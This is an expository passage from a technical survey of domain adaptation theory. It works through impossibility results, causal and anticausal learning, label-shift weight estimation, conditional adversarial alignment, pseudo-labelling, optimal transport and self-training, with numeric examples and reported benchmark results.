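The positive result follows from the classic bound. If the divergence and λ are both small, a classifier that does well on the source also does well on the target, so the learner can ignore the target inputs. But it cannot check that λ is small. The negative results are that, for every algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a target on which the algorithm's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

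The proof for covariate shift and small divergence uses 2,000 points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. The source is uniform on the odd points and labels them all 0. The target is uniform on the even points, and its labels are either all 0 or all 1. H contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it.

1. **The divergence is small.** Two threshold rules disagree only between their cut-offs. Any such interval contains almost equally many odd and even points, with a difference of at most one, so ½ d(S, T) is 0.001.
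2. **Covariate shift holds for both sets of target labels.** No point occurs in both domains, so a single rule can always give the right labels in both.
3. **The learner cannot tell the two targets apart.** Its errors on them sum to 1, although H contains a perfect classifier for each.

Only λ distinguishes the two targets. It is 0 if the target labels are all 0, and 0.999 if they are all 1.

The problem remains even if the source and target overlap. Suppose the source also puts a total probability of one in a million on the even points, with the same labels as in the target. A sample of 1,000 labelled source examples then has a 99.9% chance of containing no even points. The same argument works for larger samples if the source probability of the even points is made smaller. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that in realistic problems the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples,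 so any labels the learner might observe would be consistent with covariate shift.

The proof for covariate shift and small joint error builds on an example in which importance weighting can either succeed or fail completely. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They have label 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The classifier is again a threshold rule.

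| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Holds | Fails |
| Optimal joint error | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target error of the best source classifier | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after importance weighting | 0 | 1 |

The best source classifier has its cut-off at 0.7. It misclassifies the top tenth of the source, but moving the cut-off to 1 would cause twice as many errors. Importance weighting trains only on the source examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so it always predicts 1 for the target. The learner has the same data in both columns, so it cannot tell whether the weights will help or hurt.

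In this example, assuming covariate shift would determine which target labels are correct, because it holds in only one column. To prove the theorem, the researchers therefore replace the inputs above 0.9 with alternating points, placing odd-numbered points in the source and even-numbered points in the target. Covariate shift then holds for both sets of target labels, and λ is still at most 0.2. Narrowing the intervals can make λ as small as desired.

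### How much unlabelled data adaptation can require

Adaptation can also be possible in principle but require an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume covariate shift, a close relationship between source and target, and a perfect target classifier in a small class. Even so, they prove that the total number of examples needed grows without limit with the number of possible inputs.

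A simple example suggests why. N inputs are split at random into two halves, one with label 0 and the other with label 1. The source is uniform on all the inputs, and the target is uniform on one of the halves. Overlap holds, no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source, and a constant prediction, either always 0 or always 1, is correct on the target. But the learner has almost no evidence about which constant is right until some input appears in both samples. With m labelled source examples and n target inputs, the expected number of matches is mn/N. If N is a trillion and m is 1,000, the learner needs about a billion target inputs to expect one match.

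Most of these examples can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which a learner needs only as many labelled source examples as the classifier class usually requires, while the number of unlabelled target examples grows with the number of possible inputs. In the example, a single match reveals the right constant, so more target inputs can make up for fewer source labels. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so in practice a learner has to assume that similar inputs share a label.

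Unlabelled target data can be necessary even when source labels are unlimited. *Domain adaptation – can quantity compensate for quality?* (2012) proves this for learners that must choose their classifier from a fixed class. For example, suppose a learner restricted to the threshold rules above knows the correct label of every input between 0 and 1, and covariate shift holds. If the target inputs lie between 0.7 and 0.9, the learner should choose a rule that predicts 0 there. If they lie above 0.9, it should choose one that predicts 1 there. No threshold rule does both, so the learner needs to know where the target inputs are.

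### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Whether P(X) contains any information about P(Y|X) depends partly on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent. The distribution of the cause then contains no information about the mechanism, and if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too.

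In *causal prediction*, X causes Y, as when a model predicts a disease from its risk factors. The mechanism is P(Y|X), so by assumption, a better estimate of P(X) gives no information about it. Unlabelled target inputs can show that the population has become older, but not whether age has become a stronger or weaker risk factor.

In *anticausal prediction*, Y causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where the intention to write a seven produces the image. The causal mechanism here is P(X|Y). Because P(X) is a mixture of the class-conditional distributions weighted by P(Y), a change in P(X|Y) or P(Y) usually changes P(X) too.

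Suppose a blood marker is normally distributed with variance 1 within each class. In the source, its mean is −2 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, and the classes are equally common. In the target, the unlabelled values form two peaks, one at −1 containing 30% of patients and one at 3 containing 70%. A natural interpretation is that the marker has risen by 1 in both classes and that 70% of patients are now sick. Under this interpretation, the best cut-off moves from 0 to about 0.8.

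However, the same data would arise if the mean had risen from −2 to 3 in healthy patients and fallen from 2 to −1 in sick ones. The best cut-off would still be about 0.8, but the sick patients would now be below it. The unlabelled data show where the boundary is, but not which side the sick patients are on. Determining the side requires a further assumption, for example that neither class has moved very far.

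Ha and Chen study only anticausal models in their theory of adaptation with a few target labels because, they write, unlabelled target data in a causal model reveal only P(X) and are uninformative for adaptation. In an anticausal model, a change in the mechanism that generates X can alter P(X|Y), and through it P(Y|X), so unlabelled data can help.

Unlabelled target data are uninformative about P(Y|X), but they can still help in choosing a classifier. As the threshold rules show, when the class of classifiers is limited, the best choice may depend on where the target inputs are, even if P(Y|X) is already known. Schölkopf and colleagues make a similar point about finite samples, since a learner may favour simple functions that fit well only where source inputs are common.

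Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea on published results from semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and checked whether unlabelled data had reduced the error.

In one collection of 31 regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven classed as anticausal (p = 0.0156, the smallest possible in the two-sided version of the test with seven datasets). It usually helped little on the nine classed as causal (p = 0.65). In a collection of 26 classification problems, unlabelled data helped on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets but not significantly on the three causal ones. The datasets were classed subjectively, and the lack of a significant gain on a few causal datasets does not establish that there was no gain. *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, a 2022 review,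 reports similar findings for language processing.

In many problems, some inputs are causes of the label and others are its effects, and data from a single source cannot reveal the causal direction. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey, suggests that medical knowledge can often help distinguish the features that cause an illness from those that are its symptoms. It describes a method that uses unlabelled data only for the symptoms.

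*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) also qualifies the negative result for causal prediction. Unlabelled causes can help if the learner also observes another variable that Y causes. Goddard and Xiang's formula relies on a similar idea, using the average of x₂ in the target to determine how common the positive class is at each value of x₁. The negative result also depends on the cause and the mechanism being independent, which may not be true. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are likely to respond, the distribution of doses contains information about the drug's effect.

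### Which independence follows from causal structure

Causal structure also affects which distribution a model should match. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study predictors that should ignore some attribute A, such as the genre of a film. Let X(a) be the input that would have occurred if A had been set to a, with everything else unchanged. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to A if

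f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′.

One cannot observe the same review written about a different genre, so this condition is impossible to check directly. But it implies an independence that one can measure in ordinary data:

- If the label causes the input, f(X) is independent of A within each class.
- If the input causes the label, and A and Y are associated only through a common cause, f(X) is independent of A overall.

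These are the class-conditional and marginal conditions, with the values of an attribute in place of domains.

A model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review and should ignore the genre. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the problem is anticausal. Suppose 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films have good ratings, and a predictor that ignores genre is right 90% of the time for both good and bad ratings. It then predicts a good rating for 74% of the comedies and 42% of the horror films. This predictor satisfies the class-conditional condition, but a marginal penalty would penalize the gap between the two rates and push the model away from the right answer.

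Suppose a model predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and it should ignore whether the review is positive. The text causes the votes. Half the reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive and the others always negative, and readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. A predictor that labels a review "helpful" when it is detailed does so for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies the marginal condition. Among the helpful reviews, however, all the negative ones are detailed but only half the positive ones are, so a class-conditional penalty would wrongly penalize this predictor.

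The direction of causation does not always determine whether the marginal or the class-conditional condition applies. Veitch and colleagues show that the class-conditional condition can apply even when the input causes the label Y, if A and Y are associated because of how people selected the data. This requires that the parts of the input affected by A do not help predict Y once A and the rest of the input are known.

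They tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews. In an anticausal test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial attribute, then switched the attribute and counted how often the predicted label changed. The lowest rate was 1.4% with the class-conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal one. On a natural anticausal task, where they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap. When they varied the association between sentiment and label in the test data, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust accuracy in both directions.

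### From attributes to domains

Veitch and colleagues train on a single domain in which all values of the attribute A occur, and they warn against treating A as a domain label. For example, a prediction about a film should ignore the genre, but it may change if the review appears on another website. Wang and Veitch therefore derive separate results for domains. As in their retinopathy example, only the association between the label and some irrelevant factor varies across domains. The table shows which distribution matches across domains when the irrelevant factor does not affect the representation Z.

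| Causal structure | Example | What matches across domains | Guarantee for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Retinopathy from photographs | P(Z\|Y) | Error depends on the domain only through class proportions |
| The inputs cause the label, which shares a hidden cause with the irrelevant factor | Helpfulness of reviews for different products | P(Z) | None without further assumptions |
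| The inputs include causes and effects of the label | Disease from medical tests | P(Y\|Z) | The same predictor is best in every domain |

The structure that implies marginal alignment is also the one that offers no guarantee for prediction. Book buyers and electronics buyers may value detail differently, so P(Y|Z) can change even if the model has found the right features. Wang and Veitch also warn that enforcing the wrong condition can make a model depend more on the irrelevant factor.

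In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) extend the analysis to several attributes at once. In their main model, some features always cause the label, but an attribute can be independent of the label, be an effect of it, share a cause with it or become associated with it through selection. They prove that no single independence condition is right for all these cases. If the distribution of the causal features also varies across domains, the comparison must be made within each domain.

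One experiment on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, made the lighting depend on the type of toy. The correct condition was that the representation be independent of lighting within each class and domain.

| Representation made independent of lighting | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and domain | 85.4% |

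Ordinary training scored 65.5%, so even the wrong conditions helped here. However, all four penalties used lighting labels, which ordinary training did not. Kaur and colleagues also chose the training settings with labelled validation data from the test distribution. Without such data, choosing a safe penalty strength would be harder, and a strong penalty with the wrong conditions reduced accuracy to below 40%.

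### Independence does not establish invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions would change if A changed. For example, suppose A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction equals A for half the examples and 1 − A for the other half, regardless of the label. The prediction is then 1 half the time for either value of A, both overall and within each class, but changing A would change every prediction.

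Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses no variable that A affects. If A affects every input variable, only a constant predictor is invariant. For an example of an exception, suppose X is 0 or 1 when A is 0, and 2 or 3 when A is 1, with the same chance of being odd in each case. If changing A only adds or subtracts 2, then A affects X but not whether X is odd. Such exceptions disappear if the model's probabilities change slightly. The theorem does not cover continuous inputs, and the right penalty did reduce the number of changed predictions in Veitch and colleagues' experiments.

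Data augmentation avoids some of these difficulties by changing the irrelevant factor directly, for instance by brightening or darkening a retina photograph. Wang and Veitch prove that if a model must give every altered version of an input the same representation, training recovers the best invariant predictor on the original data, whatever the causal structure. The result assumes that the alterations cover every possible value of the irrelevant factor and leave everything else unchanged. This is hard to ensure when nobody knows all the irrelevant factors, and even a seemingly harmless alteration may change something relevant, as when changing a bird's colours makes it look like a different species.

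## Estimating conditional alignment from a single labelled source

Comparing P_S(Z|Y) with P_T(Z|Y) directly requires labels from both domains. When only a single source is labelled, there are two common ways to approximate the comparison. The first estimates the target's class proportions, reweights the source to match them, and then aligns the marginal distributions of Z. The second predicts the target labels and aligns the domains class by class. Both rely on a classifier trained on the source, so both can fail if that classifier does badly on the target.

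### Estimating the class weights

A classifier's predictions on the target reveal the class proportions there, provided we know how often it confuses each pair of classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed this idea for label shift, and importance-weighted CIP uses the same equation for each of its sources. Class-conditional alignment makes each confusion rate P(h = i|Y = j) the same in both domains, and P_T(Y = j) is w_j P_S(Y = j). Summing over the true classes therefore gives

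P_T(h = i) = Σ_j P_S(h = i, Y = j) w_j.

In matrix form this is μ = Cw. The vector μ holds the predicted class proportions in the target, and C is the source *confusion matrix*, which holds the probability of each combination of predicted and true class. If C is invertible, then w = C⁻¹μ.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of each class, the source is balanced and 90% of the target is positive. The classifier labels 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the target positive. Simply counting its predictions would therefore underestimate the share of positives by 16 percentage points. Source labels show that C has 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, so

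0.74 = 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₀  and  0.26 = 0.1w₁ + 0.4w₀.

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, which gives the correct share of positives, 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift the estimate converges to the true weights as long as C is invertible, even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. But a less accurate classifier magnifies sampling errors more, so the estimate needs more data.

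Sampling noise can even produce impossible weights. If the classifier happened to label 82% of a small target sample positive, the equations would give w₀ = −0.07. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore solve a constrained problem instead:

minimize ‖μ − Cw‖², subject to w_y ≥ 0 for every y and Σ w_y P_S(Y=y) = 1.

In this case the answer is w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 0. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes several other variants. One builds C from predicted probabilities instead of hard predictions, and another adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards 1.

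A third variant approximates maximum likelihood. It starts from the source proportions, uses the current estimate to correct each target example's predicted probabilities, averages the corrected probabilities to get new proportions, and repeats. If the classifier above outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimated share of positives goes from 0.5 to 0.64, then 0.73, and converges to 0.9. This procedure treats the outputs as true probabilities, so calibration matters more than for the confusion matrix.

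Every variant assumes that, within each class, the source classifier behaves the same way on the target as on the source. If its accuracy on positives fell from 80% on the source to 60% on the target, it would label 56% of the target positive, and the equations would estimate the share of positives at 60% when it is actually 90%. Estimating the weights correctly therefore requires some of the alignment that the weights are meant to help produce.

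### When matching the reweighted marginal is enough

Given the weights, one can compare the target marginal P_T(Z) with the reweighted source marginal Σ_y w_y P_S(Z, Y=y). The two are equal under class-conditional alignment, but they can also be equal without it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that equality implies class-conditional alignment if the representation space contains non-overlapping regions R_y such that every example of class y, from either domain, falls in R_y.

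Only class y occurs in R_y, so any set A inside R_y has target probability P_T(Y=y) P_T(A|Y=y). Its reweighted source probability is w_y P_S(Y=y) P_S(A|Y=y), which equals P_T(Y=y) P_S(A|Y=y). If the marginals match, these two probabilities are equal, and dividing both by P_T(Y=y) shows that the class-conditional distributions match too.

Source labels can show that the source classes occupy separate regions, but checking that the target positives fall in the same region as the source positives, not the source negatives, requires target labels.

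Suppose an encoder separates the classes perfectly in a balanced source. The target is 90% positive, but the encoder maps target positives to the source's negative region and target negatives to its positive region. A perfect source classifier then labels 10% of the target positive, and the equations give w₁ = 0.2 and w₀ = 1.8. If source and target have the same distribution within each region, the reweighted source matches the target marginal exactly, so the alignment loss is zero. The source error is also zero, but every target prediction is wrong.

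More training would not correct these weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and some set of weights makes the source match the target, the estimation procedure returns those weights. They point out that the estimate is therefore stable but not necessarily correct.

They also prove a partial converse. Let γ be the target share of the rarest class, w_max the largest class weight and D_JS the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the reweighted source marginal and the target marginal. For every class, the total variation between P_S(Z|Y=y) and P_T(Z|Y=y) is at most

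[w_max ε_S + ε_T + √(8 D_JS)] / γ.

If the reweighted marginals match and the classifier makes no errors on the source or the target, the class-conditional distributions are aligned. The bound depends on the unknown target error, so it cannot be used to certify alignment. It is also weak when a class is rare. For example, with matched marginals, a source error of 2%, a target error of 5%, w_max = 1.8 and γ = 0.1, the bound on total variation is 0.86, and the maximum possible value is 1.

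### Importance-weighted DANN

Tachet des Combes and colleagues add the weights to DANN and update them during training. All the weights start at 1, and each pass through the data works as follows:

1. The discriminator learns to distinguish target representations from source representations, with each source example weighted by its class weight. The encoder learns to make this harder.
2. The encoder and label classifier learn from the source labels, with every class given the same total weight. This is because the guarantee for class-conditional alignment depends on the worst class's error rate.
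3. The algorithm averages the predicted probabilities over the pass to estimate C and μ.
4. It solves the constrained problem for w and moves the current weights halfway towards the solution.

The same changes work for CDAN. Experiments from 2020 compared both methods with their unweighted versions on the 100 digit tasks described earlier, where random subsampling changed the class proportions. Importance-weighted DANN beat DANN on all 100 tasks, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and its advantage grew with the difference in class proportions. Importance-weighted CDAN beat CDAN on 94 tasks, and its average gain across all tasks was 2.25 points. With the true class weights, the average gains were 8.14 points for DANN and 2.81 for CDAN.

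The table shows the average gains on the standard benchmarks, in percentage points, before and after reducing half of the source classes to 30% of their examples.

| Benchmark | Gain over DANN, original | Gain over DANN, thinned | Gain over CDAN, original | Gain over CDAN, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| VisDA17 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Office-31 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
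| Office-Home | 2.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

On the thinned digits, DANN scored 83.2%. Using the true weights to reweight only the label classifier's loss raised this to 84.5%, while reweighting only the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%, and reweighting both raised it to 94.5%. DANN therefore did worse without the weights almost entirely because it aligned the wrong marginals.

These figures use the best test accuracy reached during training, which probably favours DANN. On the thinned digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes, while the weighted version's kept rising. The true weights gave higher accuracy than the estimated ones, perhaps because the estimates never became exactly right. On thinned Office-Home, for example, the true weights gave 60.9% and the estimated weights 57.6%.

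The tasks also suit the method. The researchers created most of the difference in class proportions by removing examples, and the source classifier recognized about 76% of target digits in the thinned experiment even without adaptation. Under these conditions, an encoder is unlikely to start with most target classes in the wrong regions.

### Conditional adversarial networks

The second approach uses the classifier's predictions in place of target labels. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced CDAN, whose discriminator receives one block per class, consisting of the representation multiplied by that class's predicted probability. When predictions are confident, the average of the block for class y is P(h=y) times the average representation of the examples predicted to be in class y. Even a simple discriminator can therefore detect that the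 average representation of one predicted class differs between source and target.

Appending the predictions to the representation would make this harder. Suppose the predicted probability of class 1 is 1 for half the examples in each domain and 0 for the rest. In the source, a feature averages 1 over the first group and −1 over the second, and in the target these averages are reversed. The feature's overall average is 0 in both domains and the average prediction is 0.5 in both, so a linear discriminator that receives the feature and the prediction side by side cannot use their averages to distinguish the domains. But the average of the feature times the predicted probability is 0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target.

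With 2,048 features and 31 classes, there are 63,488 products, so Long and colleagues use random projections to approximate them when there are more than 4,096.

Long and colleagues use *entropy conditioning* to reduce the influence of uncertain predictions, which are poor substitutes for labels. They weight each example in the discriminator's loss by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The weight is 2 for a certain prediction, even if it is wrong, and 1.5 for an even split between two classes.

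On Office-31, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached an average accuracy of 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with DANN, 86.6% with CDAN and 87.7% with CDAN plus entropy conditioning. CDAN is still used. For example, *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings made on different devices.

In theory, though, the predictions give an ideal discriminator no new information. The predicted probabilities sum to 1, so adding up the blocks recovers the original representation, which already determines the predictions. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective if their discriminators are unrestricted and both domains share a classifier. CDAN's advantage must therefore come from the behaviour of limited discriminators and the training process. In the shifted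 intervals example, the products have identical distributions in both domains, so CDAN cannot detect that the target labels are reversed. The lower bound for unequal class proportions also applies to CDAN.

### How pseudo-labels can lock in errors

A more direct method gives every target example a pseudo-label and adds the penalty

Σ_y D(P_S(Z|Y=y), P_T(Z|h=y)),

where D is a distance such as MMD. If the pseudo-labels are right, this is exactly the class-conditional mismatch. If they are wrong, the group with pseudo-label y contains examples of other classes, and the penalty pulls them towards the source examples of class y.

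In the earlier blood-marker example, source readings are near −2 in healthy patients and near 2 in sick ones, and the cut-off is 0. If a new instrument at the target hospital adds 3 to every reading, healthy patients there will have readings near 1 and sick ones near 5, so the classifier will label them all sick.

The penalty for the sick class then pulls both target clusters towards the source's sick cluster, while the healthy class has no target examples to align. As alignment improves, the healthy patients look more like sick ones, and predicting the labels again gives the same wrong answers. In the shifted-intervals example, the penalty is zero from the start because the pseudo-labels divide the target exactly as the true labels divide the source. All the pseudo-labels are wrong, but the penalty provides no gradient to correct them.

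For better guesses, Bouvier and colleagues require the labeller's target error to be at most β times that of the best source classifier, for some β < 1 and for every representation. A suitable regularizer on the target might achieve this, but verifying it requires target labels. Their bound on target error includes a term for whether aligned representations share the same labels, and they also estimate that term with predicted labels.

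Object counting has a similar problem, because crowds are denser in some places than others and a model should not remove this difference. *On the Theory of Conditional Feature Alignment for Unsupervised Domain-Adaptive Counting* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own predictions to split each image into objects and background. It aligns the two parts separately and adds a loss that encourages the counts from the parts to agree with the count from the whole image. On a transfer between two crowd datasets, the mean absolute error was 169 people without adaptation, 131 with unconditional alignment and 109 with their method.

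Wrong predictions can distort the alignment loss only by a limited amount. Suppose the method assigns a share ε of the data to the wrong part, and the loss on each item lies between −B and B. Each wrong assignment changes one item's loss by at most 2B, so the average loss changes by at most 2Bε. With B = 1 and 5% wrong assignments, the change is at most 0.1.

This limit compares the loss under the predicted split with the loss under the correct one, for a fixed model. It does not bound the target error or show that minimizing the two losses produces similar encoders. Also, ε is unknown without target labels. Liang and colleagues also argue that alignment within each part reduces Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on the joint error to zero, but a lower bound of zero is compatible with any error rate.

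### Matching clusters with optimal transport

In the blood-marker example, the target clusters were easy to find, but the classifier labelled one of them wrongly. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, separate these two tasks:

1. Divide the target representations into as many clusters as there are classes, and record each cluster's share of the target.
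2. Measure the distance between every source class and every target cluster.
3. Pair the classes with the clusters so that the total distance is as small as possible.
4. Use the cluster shares as the target class proportions, reweight the source and minimize the Wasserstein distance between the marginals.

For the blood marker, pairing the source centres −2 and 2 with the target centres 1 and 5, respectively, gives a total squared distance of 9 + 9 = 18. The reverse pairing gives 49 + 1 = 50. The method chooses the smaller total, so it pairs the clusters correctly even though the healthy target patients are closer to the sick than to the healthy source patients.

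The method finds the right pairing if no other pairing has a smaller total distance. This holds, for example, if each target class is closest to its own source class. With squared distances between centres, it also holds if every centre moves by the same amount in the same direction, however far. But if the marker had risen in healthy patients and fallen in sick ones until the two groups changed places, the method would pair the clusters wrongly. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the condition after training, because doing so requires knowing the target classes.

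They also argue that, under this condition, a Wasserstein distance of zero between the reweighted marginals implies class-conditional alignment. However, their proof uses a distance between collections of whole class distributions, while the training loss compares the mixtures of those distributions. Matching the mixtures is not enough. For example, if Z is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in both domains, but the positives are at 2 and 3 in the source and at 1 and 3 in the target, the mixtures match while the class distributions differ.

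The marginals are identical and the classes are balanced. The correct pairing of classes has a total Wasserstein distance of 1, compared with 3 for the reverse pairing, so the condition holds. But the class-conditional distributions differ, and the source rule "predict 1 when z ≥ 2" misclassifies half the target. This could not happen if each class occupied its own separate region and that region were the same in both domains.

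In experiments on three normally distributed classes whose means moved between domains, weights estimated from the confusion matrix failed because the classifier's error rates had changed. The transport method worked well until the classes overlapped heavily. Results on images were more mixed. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes for some of the tasks with unequal class proportions. Both weighted methods minimize a Wasserstein distance and differ only in how they estimate the weights.

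| Transfer | Source only | DANN | Weights from confusion matrix | Weights from clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS, high imbalance | 78.1% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| USPS to MNIST, high imbalance | 78.5% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| VisDA17, setting 2 | 81.5% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 91.8% |
| VisDA17, setting 3 | 78.4% | 59.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% |

Across the 34 experiments, the cluster-based methods had the best average rank, and one of them estimated the class proportions more accurately than the confusion matrix in 12 of 16 comparisons. However, neither way of estimating the weights was reliably better than training on the source alone. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues expect clustering with normal distributions to work poorly in high dimensions or when some classes are rare.

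### When self-training corrects its own errors

Self-training uses pseudo-labels to train a new classifier, without necessarily aligning anything. Given a classifier h, it chooses

h′ = the classifier f that minimizes Σ ℓ(f(x), h(x)) over unlabelled inputs x,

where ℓ is the loss. If the pseudo-labels are hard predictions, h already fits them perfectly. The procedure therefore needs some reason to prefer a different classifier.

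*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei et al., 2020) proves that self-training can achieve high accuracy on the true labels when combined with *input consistency*, the requirement that a classifier give similar inputs, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy, the same label. The main assumption is *expansion*, which means that within each class, the neighbours of any sufficiently small set of inputs form a larger set. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) notes that the classes must also be well separated.

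A simplified version with perfect consistency shows how errors can disappear. Suppose that neighbours always have the same true label, a fraction e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, and h′ is the consistent classifier that disagrees with the fewest pseudo-labels.

1. **The new classifier makes few errors.** The true labelling is consistent and disagrees with the pseudo-labels on a share e of inputs, so h′ disagrees with them on at most e. Where h′ is wrong, either the pseudo-label is also wrong or the two disagree. The error of h′ is therefore at most 2e.
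2. **Its errors spread to neighbours.** If h′ is wrong on an input, consistency makes it wrong on all the neighbours too, since they have the same true label.
3. **Expansion rules out small sets of errors.** Within a class, the errors and their neighbours should form a larger set than the errors alone. But step 2 shows that the neighbours are already among the errors, so there can be no errors at all.

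The last step requires expansion to hold for sets as large as the set of errors could be. With two balanced classes and 10% of the pseudo-labels wrong, h′ could be wrong on up to 40% of one class, so every set up to that size has to expand. Wei and colleagues' theory allows for imperfect consistency and covers finite samples.

The argument fails if a group of inputs has no neighbours outside it. For example, if a new camera took 10% of the photographs and they look unlike all the others, errors on them can persist because consistency does not link them to the other photographs. The argument also fails if most pseudo-labels in a class are wrong, because consistency can then spread the wrong label to the rest. The survey reports that Wei and colleagues tested the expansion assumption using a generative adversarial network, a model that produces realistic images. Such a test cannot establish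 how many pseudo-labels are wrong in a new target domain.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, apply expansion to domains with different mixtures of subgroups. They prove that labels can spread from source to target and that the resulting classifier can improve on one trained on the source. In the simplified setting, suppose a consistent classifier makes no source errors, and every set of target examples in a class has neighbours of that class outside the set. Then the classifier makes no target errors either. If it did, the misclassified examples in some class would have a correctly classified neighbour of the same class, but a consistent classifier gives neighbours the same label. Medium-sized animals connected large cats and dogs to a source of smaller ones in a similar way. Cai and colleagues also extend their theory to transfers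 that use a third, unlabelled dataset.

### Adapting through intermediate domains

Sometimes the shift happens gradually, as when a clinic's camera wears out, and unlabelled data are available from the intermediate stages. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, apply self-training to each stage in turn. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the classifier for stage t is

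h_t = the classifier f that minimizes Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)) over the unlabelled inputs from stage t,

where h₀ is the source classifier.

In the blood-marker example, this can prevent the failure. Suppose the readings first rise by 1.5, so that healthy patients are near −0.5 and sick ones near 3.5. The original cut-off of 0 still labels both clusters correctly. If retraining puts the new cut-off halfway between them, at 1.5, it will still label both correctly after the readings rise by another 1.5, to 1 and 5. Retraining again moves the cut-off to 3. The original cut-off, applied directly to the final readings, would have labelled everyone sick.

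Each rise has to be less than 2, the distance from either cluster to the cut-off. Retraining also has to move the cut-off away from the data. A cut-off of 0 still fits the first set of pseudo-labels perfectly, but keeping it would mislabel every healthy patient at the next stage. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee likewise requires each shift to be small compared with the margin between the classes. It also requires the class proportions to stay the same.

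Mistakes at one stage become training labels for the next, so they can accumulate over a long sequence. The method also needs data from enough intermediate stages, in the right order, and a clinic that replaces its camera all at once has no such data.

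## Detecting failure and repairing it with invariant features or a few target labels

The single-source methods can all match the wrong classes, and this failure does not show up in their training losses. Wu and colleagues check for it with a second classifier, built on conditionally invariant components and learned from several labelled sources with CIP. They compare its predictions on target inputs with those of the classifier under test, which requires no target labels.

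### Testing one classifier against another

Let h be the classifier under test and h_inv the invariant one. When h is wrong, either h_inv is wrong too or the two disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In any domain, therefore,

|ε(h) − P(h ≠ h_inv)| ≤ ε(h_inv).

If h_inv makes each kind of confusion at the same rate in both domains, and the class proportions also match, then h_inv has the same error in both. Subtracting the source version of the inequality from the target version gives Wu and colleagues' Theorem 12:

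|[ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)] − [P_T(h ≠ h_inv) − P_S(h ≠ h_inv)]| ≤ 2ε_S(h_inv).

Suppose h has a source error of 0.03 and h_inv has one of 0.05. They disagree on 6% of source examples and 50% of target examples. The target error of h is then at least

0.03 + (0.50 − 0.06) − 2 × 0.05 = 0.37.

So h has failed badly, even though its source error was the lower of the two.

The target inequality alone gives a tighter lower bound here, and it is never weaker than the theorem's. Since h_inv is wrong on 5% of target examples, its errors can account for at most 5 points of the 50% disagreement, so the target error of h is at least 0.45.

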